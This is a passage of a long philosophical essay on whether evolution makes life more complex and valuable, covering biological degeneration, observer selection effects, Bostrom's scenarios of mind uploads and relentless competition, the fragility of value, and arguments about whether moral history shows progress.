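Biologists haven't settled why myxozoans lost so many genes. Selection may have favoured a smaller genome. Weber and colleagues also consider whether so few parasites make it from one host to the next that harmful mutations spread by chance. In that case, a lineage could lose genes without benefiting from the loss.

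Simplification can also destroy the evidence that it happened. Lankester's favourite case was the sea squirt, a leathery bag that filters seawater. Its larva is a tadpole with a rod along its back, a nerve cord and an eye inside its brain. The larva then fixes its head to a rock and loses the tail and the eye. Lankester pointed out that some sea squirts have no tadpole stage, and that if all of them lacked it, nobody would have suspected that they were related to fish and humans. He concluded that other groups might have degenerated without leaving any such clue. The myxozoans support his conclusion, since biologists first classed them as protists, which are mostly single-celled. Their capsules resemble the stinging structures of jellyfish, and Chang, Neuhof and colleagues (2015), in *Genomic insights into the evolutionary origin of Myxozoa within Cnidaria*, used genetic evidence to confirm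 the relationship. Anyone who counts increases and decreases in complexity by comparing ancestors with descendants may therefore miss some of the largest decreases.

Cave animals show how quickly an organ can be lost. The Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* has sighted populations in rivers and blind, pale ones in 33 known caves. According to Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues (2024), in *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, most recent studies put the origin of the cave fish between 20,000 and 200,000 years ago. In the four cave populations whose genomes they compared, they found broken versions of only four of the vision genes they checked, and each population still had working copies of all four. Most of the genetic instructions for an eye can survive after the eye is lost. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* reports that in every cave vertebrate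 whose embryos biologists have examined, the eye starts to form normally and then degenerates.

But a blind fish needn't be simpler overall. *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* points out that the cave fish have more taste buds and larger olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that process smell. Lankester called an animal degenerate only if it ended up fitted to a less complex life as a whole, so he would have asked whether these gains made up for the loss of the eyes.

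Lankester also applied his argument to people and concluded that we "are as likely to degenerate as to progress". His zoology doesn't support those odds, because a list of simplified animals shows only that simplification is possible. We would need to count all the lineages, including those that became more complex, to know how likely it is. His evidence about people was worse, as it relied on his opinion that nobody had improved on Greek sculpture and on a ranking of living peoples based on the racial assumptions of his time.

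His point about easy food and safety is more useful. Humans have made both much easier to get, but that alone doesn't make us like *Sacculina*, which can do without a gut because its host crab digests its food. Our descendants would probably lose an ability if people born without it had as many children as everyone else, or more. Lankester thought that humans could avoid degeneration by studying its causes, which is advice rather than a prediction that they will avoid it.

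### Would we have seen this history anyway?

We know about the growth of complexity because it produced observers. Bostrom argues against the Panglossian view by appealing to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places with observers get observed. He asks us to suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone who can wonder about it. The inhabitants of the remaining planets would all look back on a long and successful history like ours.

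To see how much this matters, suppose that either half of all planets with life eventually produce observers or only one in 1,000 does, and that we start by thinking these two hypotheses equally likely. Life on Earth did produce observers, which is 500 times as likely on the first hypothesis (0.5 divided by 0.001). A straightforward update therefore favours the first by 500 to 1, giving it a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

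But we could never have found ourselves on a planet without observers, so perhaps we should update only on the fact that observers exist somewhere. If life has begun on 10,000 planets, the first hypothesis makes this practically certain and the second gives it a 99.995 per cent chance, so the evidence favours neither. This result depends on life having begun on many planets. With 1,000 such planets, the second hypothesis gives only a 63 per cent chance of any observers, so the evidence favours the first by about 1.6 to 1. If life began only on Earth, the evidence again favours the first by 500 to 1.

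Shulman and Bostrom ask whether evolution's success is evidence that engineers could build a human-level mind, and they compare two rules for reasoning about such cases. Under one of them, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in some class. If the class is intelligent beings that evolved, then every one of them comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether it evolves easily or only rarely. Finding ourselves on such a planet is then no evidence for either possibility.

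The other rule adds the self-indication assumption, under which our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. With 10,000 living planets, about 5,000 would have observers under the first hypothesis and about 10 under the second. If each of these planets has a similar number of observers, the first hypothesis is again 500 times as likely. Bostrom's objection therefore succeeds only under the rule without this assumption, and philosophers haven't agreed on which rule is right.

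The self-indication assumption has some odd consequences. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Under the rule, someone who knows this and finds that she exists should think tails 100 times as likely as heads before learning anything else. Shulman and Bostrom also apply it to the hypothesis that only one living planet in 10 to the power of 1,000 produces human-level intelligence. Even if all our other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who followed the rule would happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. Many people will think a rule shouldn't settle a question about biology so completely before anyone has examined the biological evidence.

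Optimists have a further reason to be wary of the self-indication assumption. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop living planets from producing civilisations that spread across the galaxy. The assumption favours explanations on which many beings like us exist, and there can be many more of them if the barrier comes *after* intelligence evolves. For example, travel between stars might be impractical, or civilisations might almost always destroy themselves before they spread. So the assumption can make a short future seem more likely, even though it also makes the evolution of intelligence seem easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that the calculation changes again if many observers live in computer simulations.

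The timing of our evolution is evidence under either rule, because observers could have appeared earlier or later. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared earlier. He also saw no reason why the typical time should match how long a planet stays habitable. The typical time is therefore probably much longer, which would mean that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

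The same dates limit how lucky we can have been. The economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If Earth has used 80 per cent of its habitable time, then among planets that complete all their hard steps, the share that finish this early is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is 21 per cent for seven steps and about one in five billion for 100. Our history may therefore contain a few enormous strokes of luck, but very probably not hundreds, and ordinary evolution must account for the rest.

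None of this lets us predict what will happen to our descendants. The 500 to 1 figure, if we accept it, concerns how often life produces observers and leaves open what happens to them afterwards. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* makes a similar point about ancestry. Every human has an unbroken chain of ancestors going back to the first cells, through at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9 per cent of species have died out. It would be a mistake to infer that our line will be equally lucky in future, since anyone able to consider the question must have ancestors who survived.

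### Octopuses, cooperation and technology

A better reason for optimism about intelligence is that something like it has evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours more recently, are also clever. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence, and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has used it to argue that something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve.

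Convergence largely avoids the selection effect, because observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry but needn't find intelligent animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergence as good evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains without extraordinary luck.

They also describe its limits. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks. No other living species has reached our level, although this may be partly because humans have occupied the niche and driven many other species extinct.

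A more serious problem for forecasting our own line is that convergence shows what tends to evolve somewhere among many lineages, so it supports predictions about the record as a whole rather than about any one lineage. The octopus's relatives include oysters and clams, which have no heads, though Lankester thought they descended from active animals with heads. Evolution also converges on losses, as in the cave animals from many distantly related groups that have independently lost their eyes or kept only reduced ones. Repeated evolution is therefore evidence that similar conditions produce similar results, whether more complex or less.

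In *Nonzero*, the journalist Robert Wright gives a reason to expect a continuing push towards complexity. Bostrom cites the book for the view that the history of life and human history both show a trend in that direction. Wright argues that natural selection and cultural change both reward cooperation that benefits everyone involved. Cells that work together in a body can do things that single cells can't, and societies that trade can outdo those that don't. Each success also creates new opportunities to cooperate. A forecast of growing complexity in our own lineage requires a push that doesn't weaken as a lineage moves away from the floor, and if Wright is right, it needn't weaken.

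But organisms can benefit from exploiting others as well as from cooperating with them. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* lives off crabs, whose bodies depend on cooperation among cells. Cooperation can also make a whole more complex while its members become simpler. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their ancestors' genes. Wright's argument therefore gives some reason to expect human societies to become larger and more intricate, but less reason to expect the individuals in them to become more complex.

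The best evidence about the next few centuries comes from culture and technology, which can change what people can do within a single lifetime. Bostrom has said that biological evolution is no longer the main cause of change in the human condition, and that we are gaining ways to modify human nature directly, such as gene therapy and cognitive enhancement drugs. This is a good reason to expect that any descendants we have will be more capable. The fossil record is largely irrelevant to this forecast, because recent technological progress would be just as good evidence if animals had never become more complex.

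Technology can also advance without our bodies becoming more complex. A telescope lets a person see further than an eagle but adds no new kind of cell. Gene therapy might eventually change our descendants' bodies and brains, but the direction would depend on what people chose and which changes helped them compete with rivals. Technology could instead end our lineage. Bostrom thinks that the greatest risks to humanity's existence come from our own inventions, and his examples include engineered pathogens and future nuclear arms races.

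## Could life grow more complex and lose everything we value?

Suppose no such disaster ends our lineage, and its complexity and intelligence keep rising for millions of years. For the argument to succeed, the things we value would have to increase too, or at least survive. But natural selection keeps traits that help their bearers reproduce. However much we value consciousness, friendship and music, it would keep them only while they helped reproduction or hindered it very little.

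Bostrom's main objection to the Panglossian view is that the future could grow ever more intricate and intelligent while losing most or all of what we care about. He sets aside extinction and any loss of complexity, and describes two futures in which this happens. He offers them as reasons to be less confident in the Panglossian view, and doesn't predict that either will happen.

### Minds that hire out their own functions

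Bostrom's first scenario begins with mind uploading. Engineers freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and map its neurons and connections in enough detail to run the brain as a computer program. The scenario assumes that the program would work and think much as the original person did. An uploaded person could copy herself as easily as we copy a file, and some uploads make many copies.

Next, researchers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect one person's modules to another's. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which creates pressure to adopt the standard. For this to happen, mental abilities must be fairly cleanly separable, and a language module from one mind must be useful to another mind.

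Uploads then start buying services they used to perform themselves. Someone who needs arithmetic only for her accounts can rent an arithmetic module when she does them. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Bostrom compares uploads who refuse to outsource to people who grow their own vegetables. They may enjoy doing the work themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time the outsourcers displace them. This step assumes that rented modules are cheaper even after the cost of communicating with them, and that uploads turn their savings into more copies or more resources.

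The savings needn't be large. If hobbyists and outsourcers start in equal numbers and the outsourcers multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation, there will be about 21,000 outsourcers for every hobbyist after 1,000 generations. If each generation of copies takes a week, this will take only about 19 years.

At the end of the process, only a network of modules trading with one another remains. Bostrom compares the network to a company, which is highly complex but has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. When a company no longer serves anyone, we close it without regret. He compares a single module to a piece of brain tissue, which a surgeon may remove without wronging it if the rest of the brain then works better. If neither the modules nor the network is conscious, this clever society has nobody to benefit from its wealth. Bostrom doesn't object to the modules being machines,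 since he thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious animal.

The scenario therefore also assumes that consciousness can disappear while intelligence remains. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that this may be false. Perhaps any agent that can model both itself and the world is conscious to some degree. If so, even very harsh competition would leave plenty of consciousness. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out or rely on it.

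Bostrom also considers whether outsourcing might stop much earlier. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module that had developed alongside it, and both might need a matching executive module. Similarly, companies keep many tasks in-house because dealing with outsiders adds costs. If coordinating separate modules is difficult enough, the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about as large as a human mind. But Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and a different design may do better once modules can exchange signals at high speed and be copied at will. Even if the most efficient unit were as complex as a human mind, it might work in a completely different way.

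### Work without play

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they no longer do the things that people now enjoy for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and bringing up children. Our taste for these activities helped our ancestors reproduce, but in future the fittest way of life might be non-stop repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Workers who never dance would have more time to work, so they could afford more copies of themselves.

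This assumes that play doesn't improve work enough to make up for the time it takes. Employers of humans have a reason to give holidays, because exhausted people make mistakes, but workers whose minds could be redesigned might never tire. They needn't be miserable, since selection could favour workers who liked the work. Even so, most people would think a world of contented workers who never played had lost a great deal.

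Both scenarios need competition so intense that small inefficiencies matter. Bostrom explains that people in rich countries don't face such competition because the economy has grown faster than the population for about two centuries. Average income can rise only while this continues. The population has grown more slowly because couples can have at most about one child a year, each child takes about fifteen years to mature, and most couples want far fewer children than they could support.

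Uploads would have no such biological limits. If an upload and all her copies copied themselves once a week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them within a year. No economy could grow that fast, and a welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to copy themselves, and those who spent anything on hobbies would be outnumbered by those who didn't. The pressure in both scenarios therefore depends on people being free to copy themselves without limit, and on enough of them wanting to.

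### Why we enjoy what we enjoy

Bostrom argues that evolution could remove love and play, even though it took so long to produce them, because human motives no longer match what maximises reproduction. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men have that ambition. We want sex, affection and children to care for. These desires led to many offspring before contraception and lead to far fewer now.

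Bostrom expects that our motives would adapt if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could change faster than genes. He cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

But this mismatch can't explain all our apparently useless pleasures, because people were already dancing and joking in the Stone Age, when their motives fitted their circumstances better. One explanation is that demanding displays are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens can judge his health by it. Wit and dancing might have shown in the same way that someone had a good brain and body. If future beings also need to prove their qualities, perhaps they will keep music and play to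 do so.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. There may also be easier ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than an expensive watch, and future beings could hire auditors to inspect their minds directly. Such proof would still be hard to fake, but an honest agent could provide it with much less effort than it takes to grow a tail or learn the violin. And displays that use up a lot of effort or resources needn't be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth, and gangs fight to show that they are dangerous. Future beings might compete by some method that used just as many resources and gave nobody any pleasure.

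In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why we have many separate desires, although natural selection favours only reproductive success. In principle, an animal could want only to spread its genes and work out everything else from that. It would eat because starvation prevents reproduction, and it would never invent condoms. But early brains couldn't reason about distant effects. Eating fruit in autumn might help an animal survive the winter and breed in spring, but animals couldn't know this, so they evolved to find fruit delicious. They also evolved to find nesting, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out rewarding.

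When our ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Evolution makes small changes to existing designs, so adding a planner to a brain that already had many desires was far easier than rebuilding the brain around a single goal. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". He suggests that another billion years of natural selection might turn us into creatures that care only about reproduction.

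### How much would it matter to lose one of them?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that losing just one of our values could leave the future with almost no worth. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but never gets bored, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time. A second mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it has endless feelings of friendship and discovery without friends or discoveries. A third makes real discoveries but feels nothing. *Complexity of value*, a short reference article on these ideas, compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's telephone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

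These examples support the claim that some values are essential, but not that every value is, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A future without a sense of humour would be poorer, but it could still contain love and adventure. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most damage, and says that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

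How much value we should expect to survive depends heavily on how its parts combine. Suppose a future's worth depends on five things, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving. If each contributes a fifth of the total, we should expect to keep 80 per cent of the value. If the future is worthless unless all five survive, we should expect to keep only about 33 per cent. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) also treats value as a product of factors in arguing that an excellent future is fragile. Real values probably combine in both ways, since losing music would be much less serious than losing consciousness.

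Yudkowsky argues that a species could succeed without getting bored. Defenders of the argument might hope otherwise because exploring is useful, but he says an efficient agent would explore only while it expected to benefit, then repeat the best option it had found. The human desire for constant novelty is one way of making an animal explore, so selection may well keep some kind of curiosity while losing the kind that makes people read novels.

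He claims more broadly that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth, partly because most possible minds lack the values we consider essential. That reason would be decisive if our successors were picked at random from all possible minds. But descendants inherit much from their ancestors, and designers usually have preferences about what they build, so the rarity of good minds among possible minds doesn't tell us how rare they will be among our successors.

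Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series as MacAskill's, makes a similar point about small targets. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, and very few genomes produce wings, but engineers build aeroplanes and wings have evolved more than once. Wings evolved because they helped animals reproduce, so selection will produce a good future only if what makes lives good also helps living things reproduce. People could instead bring about a good future deliberately, as engineers who wanted to fly built aeroplanes, provided that people stay in control for long enough.

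### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Natural selection already favours creatures that behave roughly as if they wanted this, but we behave that way because of a mess of habits and desires that we barely understand. Hanson thinks that in varied and changing environments a creature with one clear goal would do better, because it could work out what served that goal in each new situation. He applies the prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, and to groups that reproduce as a unit.

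The prediction holds only if environments change enough to make habits unreliable. An agent who wants descendants must also understand what produces them. Yudkowsky points out that biologists have only recently worked this out, so an ancient human who tried to maximise reproduction would have done badly. Our descendants will have this knowledge, which is a reason to think that Hanson's change could happen much sooner than a billion years from now.

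But selection acts on what creatures do. If a parent who loves her children for their own sake behaves exactly like one who raises them only to have grandchildren, selection can't favour either. Hanson's argument therefore gives us reason to expect selection against love only where the two would behave differently, for instance if abandoning a sick child would let a parent raise two healthy ones. Such cases might be common in a rapidly changing world.

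Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and expects it to disturb the few other people who care about the distant future. He is less troubled himself, partly because he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird. He also thinks the only way to prevent the change is worse. A government covering the whole civilisation would have to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly decaying while it held on to its old values. It would also be safe only until it met aliens who had kept evolving. In a note added later the same day, he allows that in some stable arrangements the best way to reproduce might also serve other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such an arrangement for very long.

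A reader of *On Evolved Values* accepted that evolution would probably produce beings who deliberately pursue evolutionary fitness, but said that in ordinary genetic evolution the goal would be inclusive fitness, which includes the success of relatives who aren't one's descendants, such as nieces. The reader was also less worried, because natural selection produced all our instincts, including the ones we like.

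### Could competition produce our values again?

Beren (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that fierce competition can't always destroy what we value, because humans evolved under it. Like Robert Wright, Beren thinks competition rewards cooperation, and he adds that selection can therefore favour affection and loyalty. Anger makes people punish cheats, while play and curiosity help them learn. Many other animals seem to have similar drives. Beren therefore thinks a society of many competing artificial minds might develop values we would recognise.

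He also argues that competition needn't make everything alike. Plankton compete intensely for light in fairly uniform water, yet they include an enormous number of species. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which stops it from taking over. This is good evidence against a future with only one kind of creature, but it doesn't show that creatures in a diverse future would live worthwhile lives, since plankton presumably don't.

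Beren lists the conditions under which cooperative values would evolve. Agents must have roughly equal power, because an agent that dominates the others doesn't need their cooperation. They must also meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and be able to gain from trade. Finally, they mustn't be too good at calculation. Beren regards rules such as "don't steal" as shortcuts for people who can't work out every consequence. An agent that could always calculate whether a particular theft would benefit it might cooperate most of the time without having any moral values.

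Future minds could easily fail to meet these conditions. They might differ hugely in power, or read one another's thoughts so well that trust became unnecessary. Some might merge with their partners instead of befriending them. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, another copy of the talk, adds that affection comes in degrees, from merely associating a companion with food to seeking out particular friends, grooming them, feeling better in their company and trying to further their interests. Competition could reliably produce the weakest form without ever producing the strongest.

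Beren has shown that competition *can* produce our values, which makes Bostrom's scenarios less likely than if competition only eroded values. But competition among mortal animals that can't copy themselves is weak evidence about competition among uploads. Competition also often produces nothing we would call a value, as it has among plankton and bacteria.

### Compete now, enjoy later

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings who keep consciousness and the activities they enjoy for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways they could lose to more efficient rivals. They might run out of resources and die out, or survive in the same numbers or more while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But it needn't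 be worse than the present because, as the commenter Carl pointed out, a small share of enormous wealth could still do more good than we do now. Bostrom grants that robots without experiences could make eudaemonic agents better off by adding to the total wealth.

Eudaemonic agents could also avoid losing. If music makes them less competitive, they can give it up, work as hard as everyone else, and return to it once they have won. Carlsmith calls this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness would behave the same as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips until it was time to use what they had won.

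This plan works only if the competition ends. If it never does, anyone who stops to play music falls behind those who don't, and people could postpone playing forever. Hanson similarly argues that those who spend resources on their own values instead of reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer.

The plan also depends on successors staying loyal to the values that everyone is saving to serve. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing those values on intact, the chance that they survive 100 generations is about 37 per cent, and for 1,000 generations it is about one in 23,000. Bostrom thinks that error-correcting codes could prevent almost all copying mistakes, but a perfect copy may still change as it learns, grows or acquires new abilities. He suggests that people who alter their own minds could first give a trusted friend, or a copy of themselves,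 the power to undo the change.

Such precautions take time and resources. Carlsmith lists this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, because agents who don't mind what their successors value can skip the precautions. The most reckless lineages might then spread fastest. But these agents gain only the time and resources they save, and if the precautions come to require little enough of either, the advantage could be too small to matter before the competition ends.

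Carlsmith worries most about rivals he calls locusts, which value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Agents who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They couldn't make a deal with the locusts to slow down either, because the locusts would gain nothing from it. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel and warfare, which nobody can be very confident about. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defending territory in space is easier than conquering it, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

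In an open conflict, eudaemonic agents might bargain for safety. Bostrom doubts that a war would divide eudaemonic agents from the rest. Alliances would probably contain both kinds, and each alliance would need recruits. If agents could inspect one another's minds and bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could join the side that eventually won in return for protection that their allies could never withdraw. They would need something to offer while the outcome was still in doubt, so agents who had already become negligible would get nothing, and many others might die in the war.

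Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, is more hopeful. He argues that a world's goodness depends mostly on how hard people deliberately try to make it good, and that altruistic values will probably gain influence. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because it depends on many interacting factors, many of which we don't yet know.

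### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom says we don't know whether evolution would lead to either of his scenarios by default, and he thinks current evidence gives us no great confidence that the default is desirable. This is fair, since we can't judge how likely disaster is from two imagined futures, and an optimist could imagine two pleasant ones. But the scenarios show that the past connection between complexity and value depended on conditions such as slow reproduction and minds that couldn't be taken apart. Technology could change those conditions, so the connection's long history is only weak evidence that it will continue.

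If one of the bad futures is the default, Bostrom thinks humanity could avoid it only by changing which kinds of beings prosper. We might, for example, tax outsourcing to subsidise eudaemonic agents. A country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous ones, so the policy would need what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself.

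Hanson's argument suggests that such a policy would be hard to sustain. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval, and in time they might change its rules. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have to prevent its subjects from evolving into beings who would overthrow it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts, but he finds the necessary control frightening and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children so that none could replace him. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton might reduce some risks while making others worse, including the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny, and he leaves open whether anyone should try to create one now.

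## Would more intelligent descendants have better values, or only different ones?

Our descendants might prevent Bostrom's bad futures if they foresaw them and cared enough to act. Many people expect that they would, because they think intelligence improves people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. History seems to support this, since slavery, torture and wars of conquest lost most of their respectable defenders over the same centuries that people learned far more about the world.

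But everyone who judges this history is a product of it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) that, almost by definition, people who accept the moral views of their own time will find those views closer to the truth than earlier ones. Someone raised on Spartan warrior values would have thought that we had gone wrong. Forethought makes the same point with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different places along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at them.

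A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Schwitzgebel imagines that a culture's values are its positions on 26 questions, such as how much racial equality or sexual purity matters, and that these positions shift at random. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose there are 25 questions and each position moves up or down by 0.02 per generation, with equal chance. Because random moves partly cancel out, the expected squared distance between two generations' values, rather than the distance itself, grows in proportion to the time between them. It increases by 25 × 0.02², or 0.01, per generation, so the typical distance after n generations is about 0.1 × √n.

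Suppose someone alive today rates every generation by how closely its values match her society's. The typical distance is 1.0 for people 100 generations ago, 0.5 for people 25 generations ago, and 0.1 for her parents' generation, which looks to her like a long improvement that has recently sped up. But the same formula applies to the future, so she should expect values to be about 0.5 away from hers in 25 generations and 1.0 away in 100. By her rating, she should expect values to decline as fast as they seem to have improved, although the process did not change when she was born.

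The model is only an illustration, and it doesn't apply where people today value something that has its own trend. We value long life, for example, and life expectancy has risen as medicine and sanitation have improved. If it keeps rising, we will rate the future higher on that point even if its people disagree with us about everything else. Someone who valued complexity for its own sake could also rate the future higher on that point if complexity kept rising. People can also want their own society to change, as a vegetarian among meat-eaters does. And if positions can vary only within limits, as on Schwitzgebel's scale from −1 to +1, the distance eventually stops growing.

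Real people also don't always think well of the present. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni studied surveys covering 70 years and more than 60 countries and, according to UChicago News, concluded that the widespread belief in moral decline may be an illusion. Some of the surveys didn't define "moral values", according to Axios' *Many people believe morality is declining — but it may be an illusion* (2023). The surveys don't conflict with the model, because someone can think that people used to be kinder and still prefer today's view of slavery. But they do show that people can approve of their society's principles while thinking badly of its behaviour.

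### Does moral history have a direction?

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, democracy and colonisation have moved in the same direction for centuries, in almost every country, and that the changes fit together in one coherent outlook. He thinks this looks nothing like random change, in which about half the changes on any one question would have gone each way. His explanation is that societies are slowly discovering objective moral truths.

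Schwitzgebel suggests how historians could test such a claim. If societies are discovering moral truths, they should tend to return to a truth after straying from it, and to approach it even if they start far away. If values merely drift, no set of values should be hard to abandon, and trends should run in different directions in different cultures. The test would have to cover many cultures over centuries or millennia.

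A steady trend could also be an accident. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post describes a random walk with momentum, in which each move makes another in the same direction more likely, so a few early moves can set a course that lasts for centuries. We should then expect to disagree with our descendants even sooner than the simple model implies, because the momentum that brought society to our position will probably carry it past us. Schwitzgebel thinks comparing cultures could expose such accidents, but cultures copy and coerce one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent discoveries would be. For example, British pressure led many countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War.

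Robin Hanson, who quotes Huemer's argument in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks the trend is too steady to be rational learning. A rational learner can't predict which way her opinions will move, because if she knew that next year she would think slavery worse than she does now, she would already have a reason to think it worse. This is true of ideal reasoners, but actual people learn slowly, so their opinions can move steadily in one direction while they are learning something true. Belief that the Earth goes round the Sun spread in this way over generations.

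Hanson's rival explanation is a stronger objection to Huemer's case. National values vary mainly along two dimensions, and one of them is strongly correlated with average wealth. Countries score higher on it as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Hanson says this dimension accounts for much of the shift that Huemer describes. Within a country, though, the people who hold these values most strongly aren't richer on average, so the correlation isn't simply due to money giving individuals more time to think. A rich country might still improve everyone's moral reasoning by providing better schools. But if wealth is the main cause, the trend depends on whatever connects wealth with liberal attitudes. Forethought suggests that societies with these attitudes may have done better economically, and that this advantage could disappear once human labour no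 longer has economic value.

Forethought also warns that we can easily overlook ways the world has become worse. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximize total wellbeing. By that standard, the fall in family size may have been an enormous loss, since the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and they now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

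The chickens in those farms also show why past progress might not continue. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. Our descendants may be able to design minds that never complain, even about servitude that is bad for them.

### Would better reasoners find better goals?

A moral realist can argue from intelligence instead of from history. Intelligent people have discovered facts about physics that their ancestors couldn't have imagined. If there are also moral facts, more intelligent beings should discover more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Singer's view that pure reasoning can discover moral facts. He thinks that anyone who sets aside bias, custom and self-interest will see that equal interests deserve equal consideration.

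Thomas Nagel agrees only in part. He thinks people could always have worked out that pain is bad and that nobody should have absolute power over another. But he thinks nobody in a feudal society could have grasped the reasons for freedom of religion, because those reasons depend on ideas about the state and the individual that took centuries of political experience to develop. If he is right, our descendants would need the right kind of history as well as intelligence to develop better values.

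The comparison with physics has a weakness. Physicists who disagree can often run an experiment that one of their theories will fail. Philosophers have no comparable test for whether a huge population of barely happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones. More intelligent philosophers might settle the question or just find better arguments for both answers.

Finding the moral truth might not lead people to act on it, either. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Externalists think that someone can know an act is wrong and not care. Forethought argues that neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalists are right, our descendants might discover the truth and ignore it. If internalists are right, they might prefer not to find out, as people today avoid being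 told how much they should give to charity.

Forethought also expects that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as very weird and even alien. If so, descendants who discovered and lived by it might appal us, and their moral progress could make the future worse by present values.

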